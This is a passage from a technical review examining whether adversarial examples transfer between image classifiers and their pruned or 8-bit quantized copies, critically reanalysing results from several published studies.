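In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) tested transfer in larger networks, but only from the original to its pruned copies. They removed 10% to 50% of the filters from ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG19 and MobileNet, fine-tuning after each pruning step, and ran seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The copies mostly did about as badly as the originals. On CIFAR-10, PGD examples left ResNet50 with 7.8% accuracy and its pruned copies with between 7.1% and 8.3%.

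The paper concludes that pruning does not undermine robustness, but its experiment measured only transfer. An attack made directly on a pruned copy might do more damage than a transferred one.

The perturbations were also very large. The PGD limit was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the common 8/255. Another attack, an iterative form of FGSM, had a limit of 1, enough to turn a black pixel white. PGD examples made on ResNet50 at the 0.3 limit also cut the accuracy of the three other networks, which share no weights with it, to between 8.6% and 12.5%. The PGD results therefore can't show whether a pruned copy inherits its original's particular weaknesses.

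The Carlini-Wagner results are more useful because that attack affected unrelated networks much less. All the examples in this table come from ResNet50, and the pruned copies were made by removing the filters with the smallest L2 norms (the square root of the sum of squared weights).

| Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner | Points lost to Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
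| ResNet50, unpruned | 78.1% | 7.8% | 68.3% | 9.8 |
| ResNet50, 10% pruned | 80.6% | 7.5% | 71.4% | 9.2 |
| ResNet50, 30% pruned | 82.0% | 7.5% | 72.7% | 9.3 |
| ResNet50, 50% pruned | 70.4% | 8.3% | 60.4% | 10.0 |
| MobileNet, unpruned | 79.2% | 12.5% | 78.5% | 0.7 |
| DenseNet121, unpruned | 83.3% | 11.5% | 83.0% | 0.3 |
| VGG19, unpruned | 79.6% | 8.6% | 78.5% | 1.1 |

The attack lowered ResNet50's accuracy by only about ten points. It lowered the pruned copies' accuracy just as much, but had almost no effect on other networks. This pattern is easy to miss in the raw accuracies because fine-tuning raised the clean accuracy of some copies and heavy pruning lowered it for others.

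The Carlini-Wagner examples attributed to DenseNet121 may not have been made on that network. Its pruned copies lost 14 to 18 points on them, while DenseNet121 itself lost only 11, which would be odd if the attacker had used it to make them. Vora and colleagues mention an attacker who trains a stand-in for the original on the same data. If the examples came from such a stand-in, the gap between pruned copies and unrelated networks would reflect a shared architecture rather than shared weights.

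Two other results from the benchmark should be read with caution. DeepFool examples made on ResNet50 left all four unpruned networks with between 37% and 43% accuracy. DeepFool normally makes tiny changes that should transfer poorly to unrelated networks, so these changes were evidently larger than usual. And when the researchers used a third way of ranking filters (the geometric median), removing 10% of them raised accuracy under PGD from about 7% to 18% on MobileNet and DenseNet121. Accuracy fell back below 7% at 20% pruning, so the increase was probably due to variation between training runs.

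Which weights pruning removes may matter more than how many. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 using ImageNet-type images, aiming each one at a particular wrong class. They then deleted 0.5% of the network's weights, without retraining, and tried the same examples again. For each example, they ranked the weights by

importance of weight θᵢ = (∂²L / ∂θᵢ²) · θᵢ²

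where L is the loss on the adversarial example. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.

Adversarial examples made with seven existing attack methods succeeded at least 98% of the time on the intact network. Deleting the least important weights made no difference, but deleting the most important ones cut success to between 16% and 51%, depending on the method.

The formula squares each weight, so small weights tend to rank low. Magnitude pruning deletes small weights, which may be why so many adversarial examples survive it. The comparison is loose because ordinary pruning often removes half the weights or more, and no engineer would choose which weights to delete based on one adversarial example. Su and colleagues used the result to design a stronger transfer attack, discussed later with surrogates.

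Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token, so they can be pruned by dropping tokens rather than weights. In *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers*, Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022) tested versions of DeiT, an ImageNet transformer, that drop the less informative tokens while running. This cut the number of arithmetic operations from 4.6 billion to as few as 1.9 billion, but it did not shrink the file, because the network keeps its existing weights.

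Universal perturbations made on the original model transferred well to the pruned versions, but less well to versions that dropped more tokens. Parekh and colleagues attribute the decline to distortion of the model's structure. A more specific explanation is that once the network drops a patch, the part of the perturbation on that patch has no further effect.

### Examples made on a pruned network

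A device owner who wants to attack a server would use the pruned copy as the source model. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (Matachana, Co and colleagues, 2020) tested transfer in this direction and the reverse, using universal perturbations. The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each perturbation could change a pixel by up to 10 of its 255 brightness steps.

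In one of their methods, Matachana and colleagues pruned a finished network by removing the 30% of units that were least active on ordinary images, in one block of layers at a time, and then fine-tuned the result. Perturbations made on these pruned copies harmed the original as much as perturbations made on the original. They infer that universal perturbations work through neurons that ordinary images also activate, which this kind of pruning keeps.

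Their other method, soft filter pruning, sets the 10% of filters with the smallest weights to zero after each pass through the training data, but the next pass can make them nonzero again. After training, the engineer removes the filters that are still zero. Perturbations made on the resulting network did only about half as much harm to the original. The pruned network was also harder to fool with perturbations from the other models.

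This comparison provides little evidence about compressed copies. Soft filter pruning shaped the network throughout its training, whereas a compressed copy starts from the finished weights of its original. The comparison is closer to a test of two separately trained networks, which share fewer weaknesses even without pruning. Isolating the effect of pruning would require a second, unpruned ResNet-18 from a separate training run. If its perturbations also did half the harm, pruning would have made no difference.

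The study's abstract describes transfer between pruned and full models as limited. This matches the results for soft-pruned networks but contradicts those for networks pruned after training.

Matachana and colleagues measured an attack by the share of images the target misclassified, including those it would have misclassified without the attack. On CIFAR-10, the soft-pruned network classified 79.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.0% for the original. The soft-pruned network's error rate was therefore about 20% before any attack, so the measure understates its resistance to transferred attacks.

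Clean accuracy was much closer on SVHN (96.8% and 97.3%), but the soft-pruned network was still harder to fool with perturbations from other models, so low accuracy does not fully explain its resistance. In the other direction, perturbations made on soft-pruned SVHN networks transferred to the original unless training also used mixup, which blends pairs of training images, or cutout, which blanks out a square of each image.

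The EEG experiments by Rehman and Shafique allow a cleaner comparison, because their pruned network did start as a copy of the original. Attacks transferred slightly less well from the pruned network to the original (92.8% of a direct attack's effect) than from the original to the pruned network (96.3%), as one would expect if pruning removed some of the weights that the original's answer depends on. The difference is small and comes from one small network.

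### Could pruning concentrate the weaknesses?

Removing whole filters or neurons works best on a network in which a few of them contribute most of the output. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* gives a mathematical reason to think such networks are easier to attack, based on how much each layer can amplify a small change in its input.

A layer's singular values measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. Suppose a layer has 100 of them, and the square root of the sum of their squares, which measures the overall size of the weights, is 10. If all 100 are equal, each is 1, and no perturbation grows. If only four are nonzero and those four are equal, each is 5, so a perturbation along one of those four directions grows fivefold, although the weights are no larger overall.

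The paper's general bound for this case is

largest stretch ≤ (1 − r) / (1 − β) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖

Here h is the width of the layer, k is the number of dominant singular values, and r is the share of the singular values' sum outside those k. β measures how far the smallest dominant value falls below the largest, and ‖W‖ is the overall size of the weights. The bound is exactly 1 with 100 equal values, but with four it is 25, which is five times the true figure, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the actual value. A similar bound covers layers where a few neurons have most of the weight, which is the case that matters for filter pruning.

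The experiments agree with the trend. Barsbey and his co-authors trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, pushing it towards fewer dominant directions while keeping the overall size of its weights fixed. Its accuracy under attack fell, and the perturbations lined up more closely with the dominant directions. They saw similar losses of robustness in ResNet18 and vision transformers. Networks with a few dominant neurons were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, whereas making the weights larger increased vulnerability only to perturbations designed for single images.

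These experiments did not compare a pruned network with its original, so they are only indirect evidence about transfer. In the first-order formula, transfer depends on the length of the target's gradient and the angle between the two models' gradients, and the theory covers only the length.

If the original model already has a few dominant filters, pruning the filters with the smallest weights will keep them. The original and the pruned copy would then be sensitive to the same input directions, so attacks along those directions should transfer both ways. This would fit the strong transfer that Matachana and colleagues found after post-training pruning, although they ranked units by activity instead of weight. But retraining with a penalty that favours sparsity could make the copy sensitive to new directions. Examples made on the copy might then fail on the original because they exploit directions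 to which it barely responds.

Removing individual weights may affect robustness differently. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) compares ordinary dense networks with networks that have lost 80% of their individual weights, using PACS and OfficeHome, two image datasets covering several visual styles. The sparse networks were more accurate at nearly every attack strength, but they had also been specially trained to generalize across styles, so sparsity may not be the cause. The attacks relied on gradients, so it would be useful to test the dense network's adversarial examples on the sparse one. If those examples worked better than direct attacks, the sparse network's apparent robustness would be due at least partly to gradient masking.

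## Do inputs made on a full-precision model fool its 8-bit version?

Inputs made on a full-precision model usually fool its 8-bit version, as long as the attack pushes them well past the full-precision model's decision boundary. Inputs that stop right at the boundary often fail on the 8-bit version. The most detailed measurements come from *David and Goliath*, a 2024 study in which Costa and Pinto ran ten attacks on small networks for microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside appliances and sensors.

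### Ten attacks on three small networks

Costa and Pinto used three image tasks, two of them from MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for machine learning on microcontrollers. A ResNet-8 network sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. One DS-CNN network detects whether a photograph contains a person (the Visual Wake Words dataset), and another distinguishes between four coffee plant diseases.

Rounding the weights and activations of the trained networks to int16 and int8, without retraining, hardly changed clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it was 88.3% at full precision, 88.2% at int16 and 87.5% at int8. On the other two tasks, no quantized copy lost more than 0.3 percentage points.

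They then made adversarial examples on each full-precision network, with settings meant to push its accuracy below random guessing. They rounded the finished examples to 16 or 8 bits and gave them to the matching copy. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. Its last column divides the int8 copy's loss of accuracy by the original's, so examples that never fooled the original don't count as failures to transfer.

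| Attack | Average length of the change | Accuracy, full precision | Accuracy, int16 | Accuracy, int8 | Share of the loss carried over to int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% | 11% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.08 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% | 13% |
| EAD | 0.09 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 68.7% | 21% |
| Boundary | 0.19 | 7.7% | 63.1% | 69.7% | 22% |
| GeoDA | 0.77 | 11.0% | 66.3% | 66.2% | 28% |
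| JSMA | 0.73 | 0.0% | 22.4% | 34.0% | 61% |
| Square L∞ | 0.65 | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% | 70% |
| AutoAttack | 0.17 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% | 96% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0.26 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 93% |

The table leaves out ZOO and a second version of Square, which often failed on the full-precision network itself. About three quarters of their effect carried over to int8.

### How far each attack goes past the boundary

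DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner L2, Boundary, GeoDA and EAD (a Carlini-Wagner variant that also penalizes the sum of the changes) are minimum-distance attacks, so their examples lie close to the full-precision model's decision boundary. The int8 copy classified 66% to 78% of those examples correctly.

AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a minimum-distance attack, and Square. The PGD versions keep raising the loss within the perturbation budget, which here was 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, about an eighth of the common 8/255. Even with this small budget, the int8 copy scored only 2.7 points higher than the original.

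JSMA changes the most influential pixel values first and stops once the label flips. Square also stops at its first success. Both take fairly large steps, so the last step probably moves the example some way past the decision boundary, which would explain why their results fall in the middle.

Carlini-Wagner L∞ looks like an exception because it also searches for a small change, though it minimizes the largest change to any pixel value instead of the overall length. Its changes were about three times as long as those of the L2 version. Costa and Pinto allowed it only ten iterations, so the search probably overshot the boundary and ended before it could move back. The L∞ version left the int8 copy with 5.6% accuracy, while the L2 version left it with 75.7%, so a claim about how "Carlini-Wagner" examples transfer to int8 needs to include the distance measure and the settings.

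GeoDA's changes were more than four times as long as AutoAttack's but transferred far worse, so the length of the change can't explain the pattern by itself. GeoDA uses a binary search to find a point on the boundary, so its examples can lie far from the original image and still have almost no margin.

The int16 results also suggest that transfer depends on how far the examples cross the decision boundary. Sixteen-bit levels are 256 times finer than 8-bit ones, and the int16 copy's clean accuracy was within 0.1 points of the original's, but it still classified 46.1% of the DeepFool examples correctly. An input that lies almost exactly on one model's boundary can fall on either side of a nearly identical model's boundary. Costa and Pinto set DeepFool to lengthen its changes by only 0.8%, instead of the usual 2%. Since the changes had an average length of 0.08, this puts the examples about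 0.0006 past the estimated boundary.

The same attacks split in the same way on the other two datasets:

| Attack | Person detection: full precision | int16 | int8 | Coffee: full precision | int16 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7.5% | 49.9% | 69.9% | 2.3% | 8.0% | 40.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.1% | 32.3% | 50.5% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 46.2% |
| JSMA | 0.0% | 39.0% | 49.4% | 0.0% | 26.0% | 28.4% |
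| AutoAttack | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0.0% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

DeepFool transferred much better on the coffee images, especially to int16. Those images are larger, and DeepFool's average change was ten times as long as on CIFAR-10 (0.80), so lengthening it by 0.8% took the examples ten times as far past the boundary. This explanation fits person detection less well. DeepFool's changes there were nearly three times as long as on CIFAR-10, but they fooled the int16 copy slightly less often. Margin explains the differences between attacks better than the differences between datasets.

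### Rounding the picture or rounding the network?

Costa and Pinto tested the full-precision network on floating-point examples, but rounded the examples to eight bits for the int8 copy. Some of the int8 failures may therefore come from rounding the examples rather than from quantizing the network.

If the int8 network rounds its input to the same 8-bit levels as a CIFAR-10 image, rounding would remove a typical DeepFool change but keep most of AutoAttack's changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, these levels are 0.0039 apart, so rounding removes any change smaller than half a level (about 0.002). DeepFool's typical change was about a third of a level. AutoAttack could change each value by up to 0.004, just over one level, and its average change was about 0.003.

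Comparing int16 with int8 gives a rough idea of how much rounding the input image matters, because 16-bit rounding barely changes the image. Going from int16 to int8 raised accuracy on DeepFool examples by 32 points on CIFAR-10, 20 on person detection and 33 on coffee. For JSMA the increases were only 12, 10 and 2 points. In person detection, JSMA changed about 46 of an image's 27,648 values by roughly 31 levels each, and 8-bit rounding cannot erase changes that large. Much of DeepFool's extra failure at int8 therefore probably comes from rounding the image.

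Another result from the study supports this. After the CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained, DeepFool needed changes about five times as large to fool it, and the gap between int16 and int8 shrank from 32 points to 6.

Costa and Pinto did not run a simple control, which was to round the DeepFool examples to eight bits and test them on the full-precision network. If the rounded examples had failed there too, their failure on the int8 copy would be weak evidence about transfer between the two networks. The control also matters in practice, because an attacker who uploads an ordinary image file loses very small changes whichever version of the model runs on the server.

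In the PGD tests on CIFAR-10 and coffee, the int8 copy's accuracy fell in steps as the budget grew, while the int16 copy's matched the original's throughout. PGD examples transferred to int8 much better on person detection than on the other two datasets. Costa and Pinto rejected the explanation that two-class tasks are less sensitive to rounding, because several other attacks transferred poorly on person detection.

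The margin account predicts the match at int16. PGD and DeepFool attacked the same pair of CIFAR-10 networks, and the networks' responses differed only on the examples left at the decision boundary. The steps at int8 are consistent with rounding the image, since a change has no effect until it passes half a level and is then rounded to a whole one.

But the listed PGD budgets, 0.0002 to 0.0008, don't fit this explanation. All are below half a level, so rounding should have restored every CIFAR-10 image and left the int8 copy's accuracy unchanged. Either the int8 network's input levels were finer than those of the image files, or the budgets used were larger than those listed. Budgets ten times larger would pass rounding thresholds near 0.002 and 0.006, which could produce the steps. This is an inference from the settings and the description of the curves.

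### A gradient cosine of zero

Costa and Pinto also attribute the poor transfer to gradient misalignment. They measured the average cosine similarity between the input gradients of each full-precision network and those of its int16 and int8 copies. It was 0.99 for both copies of the coffee network, but 0.00 for both copies of the CIFAR-10 and person detection networks.

A true cosine of zero is hard to reconcile with the paper's transfer results. To first order, a step along a gradient at right angles to the target's does not raise the target's loss. Yet AutoAttack examples made on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network cut the int16 copy's accuracy from 88.2% to 8.0%, whereas random changes of 0.004 would hardly affect that accuracy. The PGD results for the two networks also could not have matched so closely if the cosine were zero.

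The cosines also fail to predict how well AutoAttack's examples transfer. The share of the loss that carried over to int8 was 96% on coffee, 96% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on person detection, whereas the cosines would predict much better transfer on coffee than on the other datasets. DeepFool's examples did transfer best on coffee, which is consistent with the cosines, but the larger changes it made there could also explain this.

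Sixteen-bit rounding should barely affect a gradient. The TensorFlow Lite format does not allow exact gradients, so the quantized networks were converted back to floating point before their gradients were measured. The conversion removes the rounding of activations and leaves a smooth network whose weights differ only slightly from the original's, so its gradients should be nearly parallel to the original's.

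The pattern of values suggests a problem with the measurement. The int16 and int8 figures are identical on every dataset, although int8 rounding is 256 times coarser. Person detection and coffee use the same network design, but one has a cosine of 0.00 and the other 0.99. Neither bit-width nor network design explains that difference.

Two faults could produce a value of zero, though both are inferences. The converted networks may have received inputs on the wrong scale, for example pixels from 0 to 1 where they expected integers from −128 to 127. Their gradients would then bear little relation to the original's. Or many gradients may have been exactly zero. A network almost certain of its answer can have a loss gradient too small for the computer to represent, and software often returns a cosine of 0 when one vector is zero.

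A separate test on CIFAR-10 provides some evidence for zero gradients. Costa and Pinto estimated gradients by making small changes to the input. On average, 70% of the entries were zero for the full-precision network, 73% for int16 and 88% for int8. So many zeros at full precision suggest that the changes were too small to register, or that the loss was almost flat. The cosines came from a different calculation, so this evidence is not conclusive. Checking the converted networks' clean accuracy and counting their zero gradients would help decide between the two explanations.

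Other groups measured much higher values for 8-bit networks. In Rehman and Shafique's EEG study, the average cosine between full-precision and rounded int8 networks was 0.998 for EEGNet and 0.996 for ShallowConvNet, both small networks. The gradients had the same sign in about 98% of entries. Hong and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 ResNet50 with seven device models, and the quantized and pruned copies had input gradients most similar to the ResNet50's.

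Costa and Pinto cite Bernhard and colleagues as a precedent for misaligned gradients. But Bernhard and colleagues found near-zero cosines between gradients in one- to four-bit networks that were trained with rounding, so their result is weak evidence about networks rounded to eight or sixteen bits after training.

In Rehman and Shafique's transfer tests, described earlier, PGD examples made on the original were almost as effective against a simulated int8 copy as examples made on the copy itself. Simulated arithmetic can differ from what a chip computes, so they also ran the quantized networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer built for use in devices. The simulated and on-chip versions gave the same prediction for 98% of adversarial examples with EEGNet and 95% with ShallowConvNet. The chip kept some of EEGNet's operations at full precision, so the EEGNet result does not reflect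 purely integer arithmetic.

### Attacking an int8 device through its labels

Huckelberry and colleagues considered an attacker who has neither version's weights and can only feed pictures to a device and see its answers. They used the two MLPerf Tiny tasks, CIFAR-10 and person detection. The attacker sends the target 50,000 pictures from the task's training data and records the predicted labels. The attacker then trains a larger network, pretrained on ImageNet, to reproduce those labels and uses it as a full-precision surrogate. The queries took half an hour to 3.4 hours on three commercial microcontroller boards.

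On CIFAR-10, the surrogates agreed with their targets on about 83% to 84% of images. Huckelberry and colleagues used FGSM and PGD on the surrogates to make adversarial examples from 1,000 test images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tested them on int8 and full-precision targets.

| Task | Attack | int8: clean accuracy | int8: under attack | Full precision: clean accuracy | Full precision: under attack |
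|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 85.3% | 38.0% | 84.8% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 85.3% | 50.0% | 84.8% | 51.1% |
| Person detection | PGD | 86.1% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 74.4% |
| Person detection | FGSM | 86.1% | 73.4% | 86.5% | 75.5% |

The full-precision and int8 versions were about equally vulnerable. The 2.2-point gap under PGD on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance, because an accuracy near 40% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points. In person detection, PGD worked slightly better on the full-precision network, while FGSM worked slightly better on the int8 one.

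These figures probably come from different pictures for each version, because the study lists a separate surrogate for each target. On CIFAR-10, for example, one ResNet-50 surrogate agreed with the int8 target on 82.7% of images, and another agreed with the full-precision target on 83.0%. The description of the transfer step is less clear and could mean that the study tried the same pictures on both targets. If each target had its own pictures, the experiment shows that the two versions are about equally easy to attack through a surrogate, but not how many individual pictures fool both.

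Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their PGD attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. They base this on a comparison with other attacks, using figures from Costa and Pinto. On the int8 CIFAR-10 network, PGD lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, while ZOO and the two versions of Square lowered it by between 0 and 19.7. On the full-precision network, PGD lowered accuracy by 44.6 points, but ZOO lowered it by 63.6 and Square L∞ by 82.2.

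PGD's effect hardly changed between the two versions. The other attacks became much weaker at int8, probably because of gradient masking, which made PGD look better by comparison. A weakness specific to quantized networks should have made the transferred examples clearly more effective on int8 than on full precision. The comparison is also uneven because the two groups trained their own networks and used different budgets. For instance, Square L∞ had about half PGD's limit.

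They suggest that the method falls behind at full precision because it treats the target as if it were still quantized. This explanation has a similar problem, because the surrogate is a full-precision network and should suit a full-precision target at least as well as an int8 one.

They also say the equal transfer contradicts Costa and Pinto, who describe transfer to quantized networks as poor, but the two sets of results are compatible. PGD at 8/255 pushes examples far past the surrogate's decision boundary and can change each pixel by up to eight levels, so rounding the image has little effect. In Costa and Pinto's study, the attacks that behaved most like this, AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner L∞, transferred almost completely.

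The two studies used different networks and attacks, but their results differ enough to suggest that the original model is a much better source of adversarial examples than a surrogate trained only on labels. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack examples made on the original left the int8 copy with 9.8% accuracy. PGD examples made on a surrogate left accuracy at 38.0%, despite a perturbation limit nearly eight times as large. In person detection, accuracy was 2.2% with examples made on the original and 75.7% with examples made on a surrogate.

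Huckelberry and colleagues' attack may have been weak on person detection because its surrogates were inaccurate. The surrogates classified only about 70% to 72% of images correctly, compared with 85.6% for the targets. This is more likely than one of the explanations they suggest, that a two-class task has a simpler boundary, so an image must move further to cross it. AutoAttack's result casts doubt on that explanation because it fooled nearly every int8 prediction on the same task with a far smaller budget.

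### ImageNet-scale models

There is little evidence on larger int8 networks. Besides the tests by Yang and colleagues on target models with several bit-widths, described earlier, the main measurements concern adversarial patches, which are visible blocks of altered pixels placed in part of an image. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) made patches on two full-precision ImageNet transformers, Swin-S and DeiT-B, and tested them on 8-bit copies rounded after training. They used two patch attacks, LAVAN and GAP, and two ways of choosing the range that the 8-bit levels cover. The table shows how often the patches succeeded.

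| Network and range method | LAVAN, full precision | LAVAN, 8-bit | GAP, full precision | GAP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-S, minimum to maximum | 91.8% | 62.1% | 85.3% | 59.8% |
| Swin-S, percentile | 93.1% | 63.7% | 87.2% | 61.2% |
| DeiT-B, minimum to maximum | 93.6% | 64.8% | 88.0% | 62.4% |
| DeiT-B, percentile | 90.1% | 61.5% | 84.4% | 58.7% |

The patches kept about 70% of their success rate. This is a bigger loss than AutoAttack had on the small networks, even though a patch changes pixels by far more than one 8-bit level. The results omit the 8-bit transformers' clean accuracy, so it is unclear how much rounding changed the networks overall. The choice of range method cannot affect a full-precision network, yet the full-precision figures for DeiT-B differ by more than three points between the two methods. This difference is probably variation between runs, but the drop from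 full precision to 8 bits is far larger.

Guesmi and colleagues describe adversarial patches as highly transferable across quantized networks, but their 8-bit results on CIFAR-10 vary widely. With rounding applied as the network ran, the LAVAN patch's success rate on ResNet-56 fell only from 86.4% to 84.0%, while the GAP patch's success rate on VGG-16 fell from 95.8% to 41.8%. The attack and the network mattered more than the bit-width, which was the same for both.

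Success with patches is also weaker evidence than success with PGD examples that a quantized copy shares its original's particular weaknesses, because patches can transfer well between different networks. A patch made on a full-precision ResNet-20 succeeded 79.6% of the time on an 8-bit ResNet-56 and 84.2% of the time on a full-precision ResNet-56. A patch like this would probably work on a quantized copy of the ResNet-20 even if the copy had lost many of those weaknesses.

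Minimum-distance examples will probably transfer poorly to large int8 networks, as they did to small ones. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani et al., 2022) compared full-precision ImageNet networks with int8 versions produced by quantization-aware training. ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 72.1% to 70.1%, but on 8.1% of images one version was right and the other wrong. This share was 6.3% for MobileNet and 7.9% for DenseNet121. These images were ordinary photographs. Minimum-distance examples are deliberately placed next to a decision boundary, so their labels should change much more often.

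Standard tests of transfer have not supplied the missing evidence. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compares many transfer attacks on an ImageNet-compatible dataset. By default, it makes the examples on a ResNet-50 and tests them on other convolutional networks, vision transformers and five defences, but none of the listed targets is a quantized model. Adding an int8 copy of the same ResNet-50 would show which attacks still fool the model after 8-bit rounding at this scale. The unrelated networks already tested would provide a baseline.

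## Do inputs made on a quantized model fool the full-precision one?

Inputs made on a quantized model usually fool the full-precision one if the quantized model started from the original's weights and kept about 8 bits or more. Studies of networks with 1 to 4 bits report weaker transfer, as does a study covering 1 to 16 bits. But in most of these studies, each quantized network seems to have been trained separately, which weakens transfer at any bit-width.

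### Copies fine-tuned from the original

Zhao and colleagues quantized the trained LeNet5 and CifarNet by rounding weights and activations to the fixed-point formats described earlier, then retrained the quantized copies. All formats wider than eight bits had four integer bits.

Above eight bits, accuracy under attack hardly changed with bit-width in any of the three scenarios, including attacks made on the quantized copy and tried on the full-precision original. These wider formats differ only in their number of fractional bits. A 12-bit format has steps of 1/256 and a 16-bit format steps of 1/4,096, so losing fractional bits had little effect as long as plenty remained.

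At four bits, examples from iterative FGSM and DeepFool transferred less well in both directions. The size of the drop is unclear because the abstract calls transfer highly sensitive to integer precision, while the findings describe the protection as marginal. Iterative FGM on LeNet5 behaved differently, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the small gradients of a very accurate network.

They mainly blame clipping from the lost integer bits, but the 4-bit copies also lost small values. With three fractional bits, the step is 1/8, so any weight smaller than 1/16 in magnitude rounds to zero. About 90% of the weights in the 4-bit CifarNet were zero or negative. If negative weights were as common as positive ones, about 80% were exactly zero, so the copy was in effect heavily pruned as well as clipped. Testing a 5-bit format with two integer bits and three fractional bits would help separate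 the two effects, because it would keep the same step but clip less.

DeepFool was also weak against the quantized copies themselves, because its changes are often too small to move a value to the next quantization level. Its inputs therefore transferred less well from the 4-bit copies partly because some of them had not fooled those copies either.

Each copy was retrained for 300 or 350 passes over the training data, yet adversarial examples still transferred when the copy used more than eight bits. Long retraining alone therefore doesn't prevent transfer, at least when the copy starts from the original's weights and trains at a modest learning rate (0.01 here).

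### Networks trained at one to four bits

Bernhard and colleagues studied quantization down to one bit. For each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they trained nine networks with the same design of six convolutional and three dense layers. One was full-precision, four had rounded weights, and four had rounded weights and activations. The first and last layers stayed at full precision in all of them.

They used FGSM, SPSA and BIM (an iterated FGSM that closely resembles PGD), all with a limit of 0.03, just under 8/255. For Carlini-Wagner L2, they tried several values of κ from 5 to 25 and reported the best transfer for each source. The table shows the full-precision CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on examples made on each of the nine networks.

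| Source: weight bits / activation bits | Source's clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (direct attack) | 89% | 12% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| 1 / 1 | 79% | 82% | 88% | 77% | 81% |
| 1 / 32 | 88% | 33% | 20% | 14% | 29% |
| 2 / 2 | 87% | 45% | 30% | 29% | 57% |
| 2 / 32 | 88% | 47% | 34% | 32% | 41% |
| 3 / 3 | 88% | 49% | 38% | 25% | 42% |
| 3 / 32 | 88% | 46% | 30% | 39% | 32% |
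| 4 / 4 | 88% | 46% | 32% | 36% | 33% |
| 4 / 32 | 88% | 47% | 31% | 39% | 34% |

An attacker can use this transfer to cut a hidden model's accuracy from 89% to about 30%. That is a lot of damage, although Bernhard and colleagues describe the transfer as poor, and it is poor compared with a direct attack.

Adversarial examples made on the fully binarized network, which uses one bit for both weights and activations, transferred by far the worst. The FGSM and BIM results are weak evidence about transfer, because those attacks only cut the binarized network's own accuracy from 79% to 66%. SPSA gives better evidence. It cut the binarized network's accuracy to 16%, but the same examples only cut the full-precision network's accuracy from 89% to 81%.

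Among the quantized networks, the one with one-bit weights and full-precision activations produced the inputs that transferred best, for all four attacks and on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The binarized network's failure therefore probably comes from its one-bit activations, or from whatever else made it less accurate, rather than from its one-bit weights.

Transfer barely depended on precision between two and four bits. The full-precision network had 32% accuracy on BIM examples made on the 4-bit model and 30% on those made on the 2-bit model, even though the step between levels is five times smaller at four bits. If rounding were the main obstacle to transfer, finer rounding should have helped. Rounding the activations as well as the weights also usually made little difference.

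The 2-bit network with rounded activations is an exception under SPSA. On CIFAR-10, SPSA fooled this network on every image, but its examples left the full-precision network with 57% accuracy, compared with 30% for BIM. SPSA uses the network's actual, stepped output, whereas BIM uses the straight-through estimator, which ignores the steps. SPSA may therefore have exploited irregularities that the smoother full-precision network doesn't have. But on SVHN, both attacks left the full-precision network with 55% accuracy.

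On SVHN, BIM examples transferred less well. Those made on any source network except the binarized one cut the full-precision network's accuracy from 96% on clean inputs to between 49% and 58%. Carlini-Wagner examples transferred better, cutting it to between 14% and 37%.

ZOO examples hardly transferred. Those made on the networks with rounded weights fooled those networks every time, but the full-precision network kept at least 93% accuracy on them. Bernhard and colleagues ran ZOO with κ = 0, so its examples were misclassified by almost no margin and would probably fail on almost any other network.

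The average cosines between the networks' input gradients on CIFAR-10 were fairly close to zero, and closest for pairs that included the binarized network. These averages are hard to reconcile with the amount of transfer. Carlini-Wagner fooled the full-precision network directly with changes averaging 0.58 in length, while an FGSM step was 1.65 long. To move 0.58 along the full-precision network's gradient, an FGSM step made on another network would need a cosine of about 0.35 with that gradient.

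FGSM examples from the 4-bit network cut the full-precision network's accuracy roughly in half. Either many individual cosines were well above zero, or the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts the effect of such a long step.

### Networks trained at up to 16 bits

Shrestha and Großmann (2024) tested a wider range of bit-widths in *Properties that allow or prohibit transferability of adversarial attacks among quantized networks*. They trained a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10 and an eight-layer network for MNIST at full precision and at 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 bits, rounding both weights and activations. For each pair of networks, they attacked 1,000 images that both classified correctly, so that differences in clean accuracy would not affect the results. They repeated this three times and averaged the results.

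They found that all five of their attacks transferred poorly between bit-widths. They attribute most of this to quantization shift and gradient misalignment, citing the earlier work, but did not measure either. The poor transfer of several of the attacks has a simpler explanation.

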